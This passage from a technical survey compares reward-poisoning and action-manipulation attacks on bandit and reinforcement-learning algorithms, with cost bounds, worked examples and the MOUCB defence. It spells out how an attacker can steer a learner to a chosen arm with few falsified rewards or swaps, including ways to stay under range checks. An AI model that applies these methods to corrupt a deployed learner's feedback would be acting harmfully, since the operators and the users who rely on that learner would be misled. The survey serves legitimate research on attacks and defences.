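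ceiling = (learner's average for the target) − 2β(N_K) − 3σδ_0,

which is low enough to keep UCB away from the arm until the end of the run. The number of fakes it needs is about

(arm's average − ceiling) / (ceiling − r_min) · log T / δ_0².

As the target's mean falls, the ceiling approaches r_min and the number of fakes grows without limit. Below r_min, the attack is impossible.

Zeng and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assuming that r_min is at most μ_K − 3β(1) − 3σδ_0. They observe that attackers who can change rewards without limit meet this kind of condition automatically. With bounded rewards, it can be extremely strict. Their experiment with ten films uses rewards of 0 or 1, with σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and δ_0 = 0.2, so the assumption would require a target with a mean of at least 5.7. They note that a weaker condition is enough in practice. It uses the target's actual average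 at the time of the injection and the much smaller error bound β(N_K), but still requires that average to exceed 0.3 plus twice the error bound.

In the experiment, the attack led UCB to pick the least popular film in 99.68% of a million rounds, counting the fake records. When the same number of fake records was inserted at random times, UCB picked that film in 0.02% of rounds. But a film that almost nobody liked would not have met the condition.

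### Raising a target at the floor

Zeng and colleagues study this harder case in *Beyond Reward Suppression*. Their attacker inserts all its fake records before deployment, when the learner has only a few genuine observations of each arm, and wants UCB to pick the target in every later round. If the target's mean is well above r_min, the attacker can again use fake low rewards for the other arms, with an attack cost of order K log T. If the mean is at or near r_min, the attacker also has to insert high rewards for the target.

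Let R be the width of the reward range, and suppose the attacker wants to keep the target's average at a height ρ above the floor. Millions of genuine rewards near r_min will pull that average down, so it needs about Tρ/R fake records with the highest possible reward. Each of the other arms needs enough fake records at r_min to shrink its bonus to ρ, which takes 9σ² log T / ρ². The total is

Tρ/R + 9(K − 1)σ² log T / ρ².

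This is the action attacker's cost for the worst arm, with R in place of D_O and with ρ = C·D_O/T. A fake top reward raises the target's average by about R/T, just as redirecting a pull to the best arm raises it by D_O/T. Zeng and colleagues do not mention the parallel, but their results match the earlier calculation in every respect. The minimum cost is

3 · (9(K − 1)σ² T² log T / (4R²))^(1/3),

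and the attacker puts two thirds of the fake records on the target. They also prove that no attack of this kind can do better, apart from terms that become negligible for large T, and that every attack with this minimum cost must divide its records in the same way.

As discussed earlier, raising a target takes an amount of manipulation that grows linearly with T when the target has to beat an unmanipulated arm, because the attacker has to raise its average by a fixed amount. Here the attacker has pushed the other arms down to the floor, so the target needs only a small lead, of order (log T / T)^(1/3), which shrinks as the run gets longer. The same trade-off applies to an attacker who changes rewards during the run, because raising the target's average by ρ still requires a total change of about Tρ.

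The attack can nevertheless require many fake records. Zeng and colleagues tested it on film ratings, counting four stars or more as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0. Their target, *Glitter*, had a reward of 1 in only 11 of 669 ratings, and its competitors were among the most-rated films. With ten arms, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake records, or one for every eight rounds. UCB picked *Glitter* in every round after deployment.

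For comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran an attack that only lowers the other films' rewards, and never below 0. After a million rounds, UCB still picked those films nearly half the time. *Glitter* has a mean of 0.016, so the attack can make it appear better than the others by at most that much. When the gap is this small, the leading arm's bonus also matters. Han, Khamaru and Zhang's formula for UCB's pull counts gives the other nine films about 48% of the rounds, close to the observed share.

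The number of rounds that Xu and colleagues' three-phase attack must alter grows like K log T / (μ_K − r_min)², so no finite number is enough when the target's mean reward μ_K equals the floor r_min.

Epsilon-greedy is easier to attack in this situation because once an arm's average falls below another's, even slightly, it pulls that arm only when exploring at random. The attacker therefore doesn't need a lead large enough to outweigh an exploration bonus. When exploration decays like 1/t, Zeng and colleagues' general bound gives an attack cost of order √(TK log T), which is much less than the cost against UCB over long runs.

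### Attackers who leave the target alone

Rangi and colleagues forbid their attackers to interfere when the learner takes the target action, because they expect the attack cost of doing so to grow linearly with T. They need this rule for their result that, with rewards between 0 and 1, neither action manipulation nor reward manipulation alone always succeeds in episodic reinforcement learning.

The example has two states and two steps per episode. In state 1, action 1 gives a reward of 0.25 on average and keeps the learner in state 1, while action 2 gives 1 and moves it to state 2. Action 1 gives 0.6 in state 2. The attacker wants the learner to take action 1 in both states. A learner that does this from state 1 stays there for both steps and gets a total reward of 0.5 on average.

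Suppose the learner takes action 2 and then action 1. A reward attacker can reduce the first reward to 0, but the second step still gives the true reward of 0.6, because the attacker is not allowed to change the reward when the learner takes the target action. This sequence therefore always looks better to the learner than the target policy.

An action attacker can replace action 2 with action 1, which keeps the learner in situation 1 and reduces the value of the detour to 0.5. The result is a tie, as when a bandit attacker tries to promote the worst arm. Redirecting a small share of the target's own actions would break the tie here too, but the rule does not allow it.

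Combining the two manipulations avoids this problem. Whenever the learner deviates, the attacker has the environment carry out the target action instead and shows the learner a reward of 0, so the deviation looks worse than the target action by the target action's full mean reward. The attacker still cannot show a reward below 0, so if a target action's mean were 0, showing 0 for the alternatives would again produce only a tie. Rangi and colleagues assume that every mean is above 0, and their bound on the amount of manipulation is inversely proportional to the smallest mean reward of any target action.

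## Comparing the costs on equal terms

Jun and colleagues measure the cost of an attack as an amount of reward, while Liu and Lai measure it as a number of swaps. Both report costs of order log T, but only the first depends on the units of reward. If a shopping site records sales in cents instead of dollars, the first cost is a hundred times as large for the same attack.

### Two common measures

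The number of attacked rounds works as a measure for both attacks without modification. It suits cases where every intervention takes the attacker similar effort or carries similar risk, regardless of its size.

The total shift in expected reward accounts for the size of each manipulation. For each attacked round, it adds the absolute difference between the mean of the arm the learner picked and the expected reward the learner receives. Changing arm i to arm j adds |μ_i − μ_j| to the total, and lowering the reward by a fixed amount adds that amount. If the reward attacker also cancels noise, as in the attacks of Jun and colleagues, the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards can exceed the total shift.

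Some papers already report more than one measure. Zeng and colleagues count the fake records and also add up how far each fake reward lies from its arm's true mean. They call an attack successful only if both totals grow more slowly than T. In episodic reinforcement learning, Rangi and colleagues let one attacker change both rewards and actions, and they define the attack's cost as the amount of reward changed plus the number of swaps. This sum counts a swap as equal to one unit of reward, which is the full range in their bounded setting. This weighting does not affect the order of growth, but it would be a poor way to compare the two attacks, because the relative weight of a swap would change with the units of reward.

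### What the three-arm example costs

In the three-arm example, the means are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, arm 3 is the target, and σ is 0.1. If UCB runs for a million rounds, the rough count of 9σ² log T / gap² is 1.24 / gap². Arm 2 already looks worse than the target, so the attacker acts only when UCB picks arm 1.

| Attack on arm 1 | Apparent gap | Attacked rounds | Shift per round | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
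| Swap for arm 2 | 0.3 | 14 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Lower the reward to the same mean | 0.3 | 14 | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| Lower the mean reward to 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Lower the mean reward to −0.5 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

At the same gap, the two attacks need the same number of rounds and the same total shift. The reward attacker does better only when it widens the gap. If mean rewards cannot go below 0, it can widen the gap to at most 0.5, where it needs about a third of the action attacker's rounds and half its total shift.

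These figures are approximations for an oracle attacker. They ignore noise and the cost of learning the means, which affects the two attackers differently. An action attacker using Liu and Lai's LCB attack would make about 18 swaps instead of 14, because the attack lets one genuine reward of 0.9 through at the start.

The reward attacker can succeed with a smaller total change to rewards than the table suggests. With δ = 0.05 and the margin Δ_0 set to 0.3, the attack of Jun and colleagues would change one reward of arm 1 by 2.7 in round 4 and one reward of arm 2 by about 0.6 a few rounds later, again ignoring noise. The total is 3.3, about a third of the oracle's total for a gap of 0.3. As in their UCB experiment, the first large change keeps UCB away from arm 1 for the rest of the run.

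### Buying a wider gap

By the estimate behind Zuo's lower bound, keeping UCB away from arm 1 after n pulls takes a total shift of about

nΔ_1 + 3σ√(n log T),

where Δ_1 is the lead of arm 1 over the target. The total is smallest for n = 1. In the example, this takes one change of about 1.5, which creates a gap of 1.12.

The reward attacker thus widens the gap by making a larger change, which reduces the cost of later rounds by more than it adds. As T grows, the single change has to grow too, but only in proportion to √log T, so costs of order √log T are possible.

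An action attacker cannot make this trade, because its gap is at most D_K, which is 0.3 here. UCB's bonus for an arm with few pulls eventually exceeds any fixed gap, so the attacker has to keep swapping the learner's pulls of that arm until there are enough of them to shrink the bonus. If the run lengthens from a million rounds to a trillion, log T doubles and so does the number of swaps, from 14 to 28, while the reward attacker's single change rises only from 1.5 to 2.0.

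### Why a logarithmic number of swaps seems necessary

There appears to be no published lower bound on the number of swaps for a target that is not the worst arm. Liu and Lai prove only an upper bound in this case. However, a short calculation suggests that any action attack on UCB needs at least order log T swaps.

When UCB picks the target for the last time, near the end of a successful attack, the target has been pulled so often that its bonus is close to zero. A few swaps cannot have moved its average far from 0.5. Since UCB still picks the target over arm 1, arm 1's average plus its bonus is at most about 0.5. Swaps cannot lower arm 1's average below 0.2, so its bonus must be 0.3 or less, which takes at least 14 pulls of arm 1.

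With exactly 14 pulls, the average has to be as low as 0.2, so the attacker must have swapped all of them. More pulls would not reduce the number of swaps, because the total shift the attacker needs increases with n, by the formula above, and each swap contributes at most 0.7. The minimum is therefore 14 swaps, the number the oracle attack uses. In general, the calculation gives 9σ² log T / D_K² swaps for each arm better than the target.

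A proof would also have to deal with noise, which could push arm 1's average below 0.2. After n pulls, the noise in the average is typically about σ/√n. The bonus is 3√log T times as large, or 11 times in this example, so noise should not change the order.

A result for bounded rewards supports the same conclusion. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards between 0 and 1 and a version of UCB with the bonus √(8 log t / N_i). It shows that, once t is large enough, this learner picks every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. With three arms, t is large enough after about 36,000 rounds. The paper uses this property to prove that a reward attacker whose total changes are o(log T) cannot make the learner's regret grow linearly.

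Rangi and colleagues prove their theorem for falsified rewards and do not extend it to swaps, but it should cover swaps as well. A swapped reward also lies between 0 and 1, so the minimum number of pulls still holds. A reward attacker can imitate each swap with a change of at most 1, as described earlier, so an attack with o(log T) swaps would correspond to a reward attack whose changes total o(log T), which the theorem rules out.

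The minimum of log(t/2) pulls is conservative. For a million rounds it is about 13, while the rough estimate for this version of UCB is 111 pulls even at a gap of 1, the largest these rewards allow.

The same theorem shows that a reward attacker also needs a cost of order log T when rewards are bounded. The advantage of √log T over log T therefore depends on the attacker being able to change rewards without limit, and it disappears when the operator enforces a range on rewards.

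When rewards must stay within a range, large reductions are still the better choice. Rangi and colleagues analyze an attack that replaces every non-target reward with 0. Against UCB, it needs O((K − 1) log T / μ_K²) changes. They concede that this may lower rewards "too much" and offer a milder attack that subtracts twice the estimated lead. In the three-arm example, the milder attack would subtract 0.8 about eight times, for a total of 6.2, while replacing the rewards with 0 would subtract a total of 4.5.

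### How noise, arms and gaps affect each attacker

The next table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time. It gives the number of swaps, the number of reward changes when mean rewards cannot go below 0, and the minimum cost of a reward attack without that floor. All figures come from the rough count.

| Example | Swaps | Reward changes, floor at 0 | Reward changes, no floor |
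|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 5 of 0.9 | 1 of 1.5 |
| σ = 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 55 | 20 of 0.9 | 1 of 2.6 |
| Another arm with mean 0.9 | 28 | 10 of 0.9 | 2 of 1.5 |
| Arm 1 has mean 0.6 instead of 0.9 | 14 | 5 of 0.6 | 1 of 1.2 |
| Arm 2 has mean 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 124 | 5 of 0.9 | 1 of 1.5 |

Doubling the noise quadruples the number of swaps but adds only 1.1 to the single large change. The lead of arm 1 affects the size of the reward changes but not the number of swaps. The mean of the worst arm matters a great deal to the action attacker but not to the reward attacker.

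These patterns are harder to see in the published bounds. For a fixed margin Δ_0, the main term of the bound by Jun and colleagues is

(σ² log T / Δ_0²) · Σ_i (Δ_i + Δ_0),

where the sum runs over the non-target arms. Liu and Lai's bound has the leading factor Kσ² log T / D_K². Both contain the noise squared over a gap squared. But the attacker chooses Δ_0, whereas D_K is a property of the arms. When Jun and colleagues set Δ_0 = σ, the squares cancel and the noise enters only linearly, through the term σK log T.

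The bounds also depend differently on the number of arms, K. The bound for reward manipulation grows in proportion to K if the leads are similar, while the bound for action manipulation grows at least as fast as K². As explained earlier, the extra factor of K seems to come from the proof, not the attack.

Comparing the two theorems directly can be misleading, as the example shows. Let δ = 0.05 and Δ_0 = 0.3, so that both attackers aim for the same gap. The theorem of Jun and colleagues then limits the learner to 32 non-target picks and the attacker to total reward changes of 31, while Liu and Lai's theorem allows up to 281 swaps. At this gap, the rough count is 14 attacked rounds for both attackers, although the bounds make it seem that the reward attacker needs a ninth as many rounds as the action attacker.

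To show that one attacker needs a lower cost than another, we have to compare an upper bound for the first with a lower bound for the second. When rewards are unbounded, Zuo's upper bound of order √log T and the calculation for swaps together suggest that the reward attacker needs a lower cost in long runs, but the calculation for swaps lacks a full proof. When rewards are bounded, both attackers need a cost of order log T, and the comparison depends on the gaps each can create.

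### When a swap is cheaper in practice

Suppose mean rewards cannot go below 0 and each intervention has a fixed cost. The ratio of altered rewards to swaps is then (0.3/0.5)², or 0.36, regardless of the noise and the horizon. Swapping is therefore cheaper only if one swap costs less than 0.36 times as much as one altered reward. If the worst arm had a mean of 0, the two attacks would need the same number of interventions.

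Limits on the size of each change can favour swaps. A swap always returns a genuine reward, so it passes the range checks that Zeng and colleagues expect systems to apply. Suppose a reward attacker can subtract at most 0.5 at a time without being noticed. The apparent gap is then only 0.1, and the attacker needs 124 changes totalling 62. The action attacker still needs 14 swaps and a total shift of 9.7.

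What an attacker has access to can matter more than either count. If the reward is a sale that a payment company confirms, falsifying it may require access to that company's records. But an attacker who controls the shop's web page can change which product appears and let real customers produce the misleading data.

In other settings, the reward is easier to falsify than the action. Rangi and colleagues mention drones that patrol conservation areas, where poachers might falsify either the reported rewards or the actions the drones carry out. Sending a drone to a different area would probably require interfering with its flight, while falsifying its report would only require changing a message. Diverting fourteen flights could therefore be much harder than falsifying fourteen reports, even though the learner would receive the same average reward.

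The differences between the attacks in the example are small compared with the damage. A learner that picks arm 3 instead of arm 1 for a million rounds loses about 400,000 in expected reward, so an attacker who gains from that loss has little reason to care whether the total shift is 1.5 or 9.7. The choice of attack matters more when feedback is noisy and the worst arm's mean is close to the target's. With σ = 0.5, the usual value for clicks, and a mean of 0.4 for arm 2, the action attacker would need about 3,100 swaps, while a reward attacker who can lower the mean reward to 0 would need about 124 changes.

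## The two attacks when arms share structure or have contexts

So far, each arm has had a single mean reward, unrelated to the means of the other arms. On a news site, however, an article's click-through rate depends on who is reading, and similar articles attract similar readers. Using this information changes the problem for both the learner and the attacker.

In a linear contextual bandit, the learner sees a context x before it picks an arm. The context is a list of d numbers that describe the visitor. Each arm i has its own unknown coefficient vector θ_i, and its mean reward for this visitor is

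μ_i(x) = ⟨x, θ_i⟩,

which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. In a second model, the linear stochastic bandit, each arm has a known feature vector x_i, and all arms share one unknown vector θ. The mean of arm i is then ⟨x_i, θ⟩. Whether the arms have separate vectors or share one turns out to matter greatly for reward manipulation.

LinUCB adapts UCB to both models. With separate vectors, it estimates each θ_i by ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalizes large coefficients, using the rounds in which it picked arm i. It then picks the arm with the highest index

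⟨x, estimate of θ_i⟩ + b_i √(xᵀ V_i⁻¹ x).

V_i is the sum of xxᵀ over those rounds, plus λ times the identity matrix, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The multiplier b_i grows very slowly with the number of pulls. The bonus is large for visitors unlike those who have already seen the arm.

### Making swapped rewards look linear

An action attacker who knows the coefficient vectors could redirect every pull of a non-target arm to the worst arm for the current context. But the worst arm varies with the context, so the rewards the algorithm receives need not be a linear function of the context.

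An invented example has three articles and three kinds of reader. Sports fans have the context (1, 0), politics readers (0, 1) and readers who like both (½, ½). The attacker wants to promote article 3. The table gives the mean rewards and an attack explained below.

| Reader | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 (target) | What the attacker plays instead of a non-target article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
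| Sports | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | article 3 (5/6), article 2 (1/6) |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 | article 3 (1/2), article 2 (1/2) |
| Politics | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | article 3 (5/6), article 1 (1/6) |

If the attacker always played the worst article, article 1 would appear to have a mean of 0.2 for sports fans, 0.4 for readers of both and 0.2 for politics readers. No linear function fits these means. A learner that had shown article 1 only to the first two groups would fit the coefficients (0.2, 0.6) and predict a mean of 0.6 for politics readers, more than the target's 0.5. Showing them the article would reveal the error, but the learner's regret guarantee would no longer apply because it assumes linear rewards.

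*Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2023), the journal version of a 2021 preprint, avoids this problem with the randomized swaps described earlier. The attacker chooses the swap probabilities for each visitor so that every non-target arm has expected reward (1 − q)·μ_K(x), for a fixed fraction q. In the example q is 0.1, so every non-target article appears to have a mean of 0.45 for every reader. The learner then faces a linear bandit in which each non-target arm has the coefficient vector (1 − q)·θ_K and the target is best for everyone. The attack even raises article 2's apparent mean among sports fans from 0.2 to 0.45, because all the feedback for an article has to fit the same vector.

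### When the target is the worst arm for some visitors

The swaps can produce this expected reward only if it is at least as high as the worst arm's mean. Liu and Lai assume that all means are positive and that some q between 0 and ½ satisfies

min_i μ_i(x) ≤ (1 − 2q)·μ_K(x) for every context x.

This condition replaces the requirement that the target not be the worst arm. The target must beat the worst arm for every visitor, but it need not be the best arm for any of them. The limit on q is set by the visitor with the smallest gap between the two arms' means, relative to the target's mean. In the example, this is the reader of both topics, for whom the worst arm has a mean of 0.4 and the target has a mean of 0.5. If all visitors were sports fans, q could be 0.3.

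The means must be positive because multiplying a negative mean by 1 − q would raise it. An attacker can get around this requirement by adding a constant to all rewards in its own calculations. In a simulation with rewards scaled between −1 and 1, Liu and Lai added 3, and the attack still worked.

They also argue that the attack can fail if the target is the worst arm for a fixed share of visitors. For those visitors the attacker would have to redirect pulls of the target itself, and they calculate that the number of swaps would grow about linearly with T. However, this calculation assumes that the target must lead by a fixed margin. With only one possible context, the problem becomes the ordinary one of promoting the worst arm, where a shrinking lead is enough and the number of swaps grows like T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. An attack that uses few swaps therefore does require that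 the target not be the worst arm for a fixed share of visitors, but the argument does not show that every sublinear attack requires this.

In simulations, Liu and Lai varied the share of contexts in which the target was the worst arm from 0.1% to 50%. The number of swaps in a million rounds rose roughly in proportion to this share, so the attack worsened gradually.

### What the swaps cost against LinUCB

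If the attacker knows the coefficient vectors, the attack succeeds with o(T) swaps against any learner with sublinear regret. Against LinUCB, the number of swaps is O(log² T), with a leading factor of

2d(K − 1) / (qγ)²,

where γ is the target's lowest mean over all contexts. The product qγ is a lower limit on the apparent gap and plays the part that D_K plays without contexts. In the example it is only 0.05. An attacker with full knowledge could aim for (1 − 2q)·μ_K(x) instead, which would double every apparent gap and divide this factor by four. Liu and Lai leave the other half of the margin unused, which helps an attacker who has to estimate the means.

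That attacker must still know q, or a lower bound on it. It estimates the coefficient vectors from the rewards and uses lower confidence bounds to guess the worst arm for each visitor. It then uses these estimates to compute the probability of playing the target and restricts that probability to between ½ and 1 − q, so both the target and the suspected worst arm have a reasonable chance of being played in every attacked round. The attacker weights each reward by the inverse of the probability with which it played that arm (importance sampling). No weight exceeds 1/q, so a few rare observations cannot dominate the estimates.

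The resulting bound is O(log³ T), only one factor of log T more than with full knowledge, but its constants are much larger. For the settings of Liu and Lai's synthetic experiment (ten arms, d = 6, q = 0.2 and a million rounds), the bound without knowledge of the vectors is more than 400,000 times the bound with it.

The experiments do not show anything like this difference. The earlier table of contextual learners is for an attacker who did not know the vectors. An attacker with full knowledge made LinUCB pick the target in about 981,000 rounds on the synthetic data, so not knowing the vectors raised the number of non-target picks by a factor of 4.4. The largest effect was on Thompson sampling with the film ratings, where not knowing them reduced target picks by about 132,000. On the joke ratings, even an attacker with full knowledge got only about 910,000 target picks from these two learners.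 The fixed value q = 0.2 may partly explain such shortfalls, since Liu and Lai note that the target could be the worst arm in some rounds.

The journal version extends the attack to generalized linear models, in which an arm's mean reward is an increasing function g of ⟨x, θ_i⟩. The logistic function g(z) = e^z / (1 + e^z) suits clicks because its value always lies between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses its probabilities so that the expected reward is g((1 − q)⟨x, θ_K⟩), which again corresponds to the coefficient vector (1 − q)·θ_K. Against UCB-GLM, the counterpart of LinUCB for these models, the attack cost is still O(log² T) with full knowledge and O(log³ T) without it. The assumption that ⟨x, θ_i⟩ is positive is much stricter here, since a positive value in the logistic model means a click-through rate above one half. For ordinary articles, the attacker would first have to shift the scale,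 as it does for negative rewards.

### Reward manipulation when each arm has its own vector

A reward attacker can use a simpler method. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) assumes that all mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, the attacker replaces the reward with zero-mean random noise. The altered rewards still fit a linear model, in which that arm's coefficient vector is zero. The target arm then looks best for every visitor, as long as its mean reward stays above 0 by some fixed amount.

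This attack works against any learner with sublinear regret, and its total reward changes are o(T). The attacker doesn't have to estimate anything, so not knowing the coefficient vectors is no disadvantage. The altered feedback comes from a fixed distribution for each arm and context, unlike in Liu and Shroff's attack.

Their abstract gives the attack cost as O(log T), but their detailed bound on how often LinUCB picks a non-target article grows like log² T, the same order as for swaps with full knowledge. The two bounds again differ in the gap. In the example with three articles, the reward attacker gives every non-target article an apparent mean of 0 and a gap of 0.5, ten times the action attacker's gap. Both bounds have the square of the gap in the denominator, so the larger gap alone makes the reward attacker's bound a hundred times smaller.

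Garcelon and colleagues warn that very low rewards, though normal in advertising, may attract attention elsewhere. They also study a third kind of attack, context manipulation, which falsifies the information about the visitor. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) applies this attack to learners based on neural networks.

### When all arms share one vector

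When arms share a vector, a false reward for one arm changes the learner's predictions for the others. Suppose an article's features are its shares of sport and politics, and the attacker wants to promote an article that is half of each, (½, ½), over a pure sports article, (1, 0), and a pure politics article, (0, 1). Under any vector θ, the mixed article's mean reward is the average of the other two, so no false vector can make it better than both. Lowering the sports article's rewards also lowers the learner's prediction for the mixed one.

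Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) first showed in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that reward manipulation can fail for this reason, even when the attacker can change rewards without limit. In their example, the target arm has features (0, 1) and the other two arms have features (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true vector is (1, 1), so the target has mean 1 and the other two have means 3 and 1.

Suppose an attack with o(T) total reward changes made LinUCB pick the target in nearly every round. The many genuine rewards from the target would fix the second coefficient close to 1, so the estimate would be close to (v, 1) for some v. The predictions for the other two arms would then be 2 + v and 2 − v. If the attacker lowers v to make the second arm look worse, the third looks better. The two predictions add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more, well above the target's prediction of 1. LinUCB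 would therefore not keep picking the target, which contradicts the assumption.

Without the third arm, the attack is easy because the false vector (−2, 1) leaves the target's mean at 1 and gives the other arm a mean of 0.

Wang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. They look for a false vector, of length at most 1 after suitable scaling, that leaves the target's mean unchanged and puts every other arm's mean as far below it as possible. The attackability index is the target's lead over the best other arm under this vector. An attack with sublinear cost exists against every learner with sublinear regret if and only if the index is positive. If it is zero or negative, ordinary LinUCB resists all such attacks. In the three-arm example, the best choice is v = 0, which gives an index of −1 before scaling.

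Linear programming duality gives an equivalent test if one ignores the limit on the vector's length. For a target with a positive mean, the attack is impossible exactly when some weighted average of the other arms' features equals the target's features multiplied by 1 or more. This multiple is 1 for the mixed article. It is 2 in the example of Wang and colleagues, where (1, 2) and (−1, 2) average to (0, 2), twice the target's features (0, 1). In an ordinary bandit, each arm has its own coefficient, so no such average exists, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result that ordinary bandits can always be attacked through reward manipulation.

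If the index is positive and the attacker knows θ, it replaces the rewards of non-target arms with rewards generated from the false vector. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged because the false vector predicts them correctly. If the attacker doesn't know θ, it first collects rewards from the target, uses them to test whether an attack is possible, and then lowers the other arms' rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that this two-stage attack has sublinear cost against LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination, a learner designed to withstand corrupted rewards.

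Liu and Lai leave action manipulation with a shared vector to future work, but the earlier imitation argument partly answers the question. It turns any action attack with o(T) swaps into a reward attack whose changes total o(T), so if no such reward attack can steer LinUCB, no such action attack can either. The converse does not hold. With only the arms (0, 1) and (1, 2), a reward attacker can lower the second arm's apparent mean to 0, but swaps cannot lower it below the target's mean of 1.

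### Action manipulation over several steps

In episodic reinforcement learning with H steps per episode, the attacker has a target policy instead of a target arm. The policy specifies an action for every state and step.

A swap can reduce the learner's later rewards as well as its immediate one, so Liu and Lai compare total rewards over the rest of the episode, assuming that the learner follows the target policy after the current step. By this measure, some action must be worse than the target action in every state and at every step. The smallest gap between the target action and the worst action, across all states and steps, is Δ_min, which takes the place of D_K.

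Their α-portion attack leaves target actions alone. When the learner deviates, the attacker plays the worst action with probability α and the target action otherwise. For a learner with expected regret of at most R(T) over T steps in total, the expected number of deviations, and therefore of swaps, is at most

R(T) / (α·Δ_min).

An attacker who knows the environment should choose α = 1, but one who doesn't must estimate how good the target policy is, which requires episodes that continue with target actions. The LCB-H attack, which extends the LCB attack to this setting, therefore uses α = 1/H. Even if the learner deviates at every remaining step, the attacker plays only target actions with probability at least 1/e, or about 37%. This keeps the importance weights below e, but it also shrinks the apparent gap by a factor of H, so the attacker has to change more actions.

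With S states, the large logarithmic term in the bandit cost bound given earlier grows by a factor of about SH⁴. Liu and Lai tested the attack with ten states, five actions, ten steps per episode and a billion episodes. The rewards in this test make Δ_min no more than 0.6, so this term alone exceeds the run's ten billion steps. But the measured cost grew logarithmically against all three learners they tried, and it nearly matched that of an attacker who knew the environment and also used α = 1/H.

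For one learner, UCB-H, Liu and Lai prove directly that the number of swaps is logarithmic in T, without assuming low dynamic regret. The bound contains the factor H¹⁰, so it is also of little use for runs of practical length.

### Reward manipulation over several steps

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends the test of Wang and colleagues to linear Markov decision processes, where mean rewards and next-state probabilities are linear functions of features of the state and action. The attacker looks for false reward vectors that, in every state the target policy can reach, leave the policy's rewards unchanged and make its action better than every alternative. If the attacker knows the environment, an attack with total reward changes of o(T) exists if and only if the largest possible lead over the alternatives is positive. With one step per episode,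 the test reduces to the one for linear bandits.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a lead of −0.1 for the two-state example of Rangi and colleagues described earlier, which is the target policy's total reward of 0.5 minus the 0.6 that the learner still gets from the detour. Because the new test is restricted to reachable states, the attack would succeed if every episode started in state 1. The target policy would then never visit state 2, so the attacker could lower all rewards there and make the detour worth 0. Rangi and colleagues rule this out by forbidding any interference with target actions, even in states that a successfully attacked learner would rarely visit.

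For an attacker who does not know the environment, the guarantee is much weaker. The attack first steers the learner towards the target policy for about √T episodes while collecting data, then switches to fixed penalties for deviations. If both stages pass their checks and several further assumptions hold, the total change is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. A failed check doesn't prove the environment is safe, since another attack might still work.

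The experiments used three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a two-legged robot run and balancing a pendulum. None of these is linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained a neural network to find approximately linear features and applied their test to those. In runs of up to 20,000 episodes, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test classed as attackable and failed in 88% to 95% of those it classed as robust, depending on the task and the measure of success. Because training is random, the same task could be attackable with one set of learned features and robust with another. The test therefore predicts only whether attacks will succeed against a particular set of features, and an operator could not use it to declare the task itself safe.

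### Several learners and mixed attacks

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) compares action manipulation, reward manipulation and a mixture of the two in environments where several learners act at once. Each learner's reward can depend on what the others do, so it may shift even without an attack.

The combined attack of Rangi and colleagues, described earlier, suggests why mixing the two attacks helps, though extending it to several learners is an inference. Suppose that whenever any learner deviates from its target action, the attacker makes the environment carry out every learner's target action and shows a reward of 0 only to the learners that deviated. The state then develops as it would under the target policies, and no learner's feedback depends on the others' choices. If every target action has a mean reward of at least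 r > 0, each deviation lowers the learner's expected reward by at least r. A learner with regret at most R(T) therefore deviates at most R(T)/r times in expectation, and the attacker has to act only in those steps.

The attacker cannot do this with either manipulation alone. By changing only actions, it can punish a deviating learner only if some combination of actions gives that learner less reward than the target policies do. By changing only rewards, it cannot stop a deviation from moving all the learners to a state where even the target actions give higher rewards.

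## Defences against one attacker and against both

An operator can defend a bandit algorithm by changing its learning rule so that a limited amount of false feedback cannot mislead it for long, or by checking the feedback outside the algorithm. Liu and Lai changed the learning rule to defend against action manipulation, and argued that existing defences against falsified rewards would not help. This is true of only some of those defences.

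### Allowing for a known number of swaps

Liu and Lai's defence, MOUCB (maximum offset UCB), requires the operator to know an upper limit A on the number of swaps. As shown earlier, A swaps can shift the apparent mean of arm i by at most (A / N_i) · D, where D = μ_max − μ_min is the true spread of the means. MOUCB adds an estimate of this offset to UCB's index, so the best arm's index stays above its true mean even if the attacker uses every swap on that arm.

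The offset is limited because the swapped rewards still come from real arms. An attacker who can set a reward to any value has no such limit, and MOUCB's guarantee does not cover this attacker.

The learner does not know D, and the swaps distort the averages it would use to estimate D. MOUCB therefore begins by pulling every arm 2A times. With at most A swaps in total, the attacker can then shrink the observed difference between the best and worst arms by at most D · A / (2A), or half of D. Ignoring noise, the true difference is therefore at most twice the observed one.

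Let w(N) = σ √( (2K / N) · log(π² N² / (3δ)) ), the earlier bound on the noise in an average that mixes several arms. After the first 2AK rounds, MOUCB picks the arm a with the highest

m_a + w(N_a) + (2A / N_a) · max over i, j of { m_i − m_j + w(N_i) + w(N_j) },

where m_i is the learner's average for arm i. The maximum is the observed spread plus an allowance for noise, and the factor 2 makes up for what the swaps may have hidden. The last term falls like 1/N_a, so it matters little once the arm has many more pulls than A.

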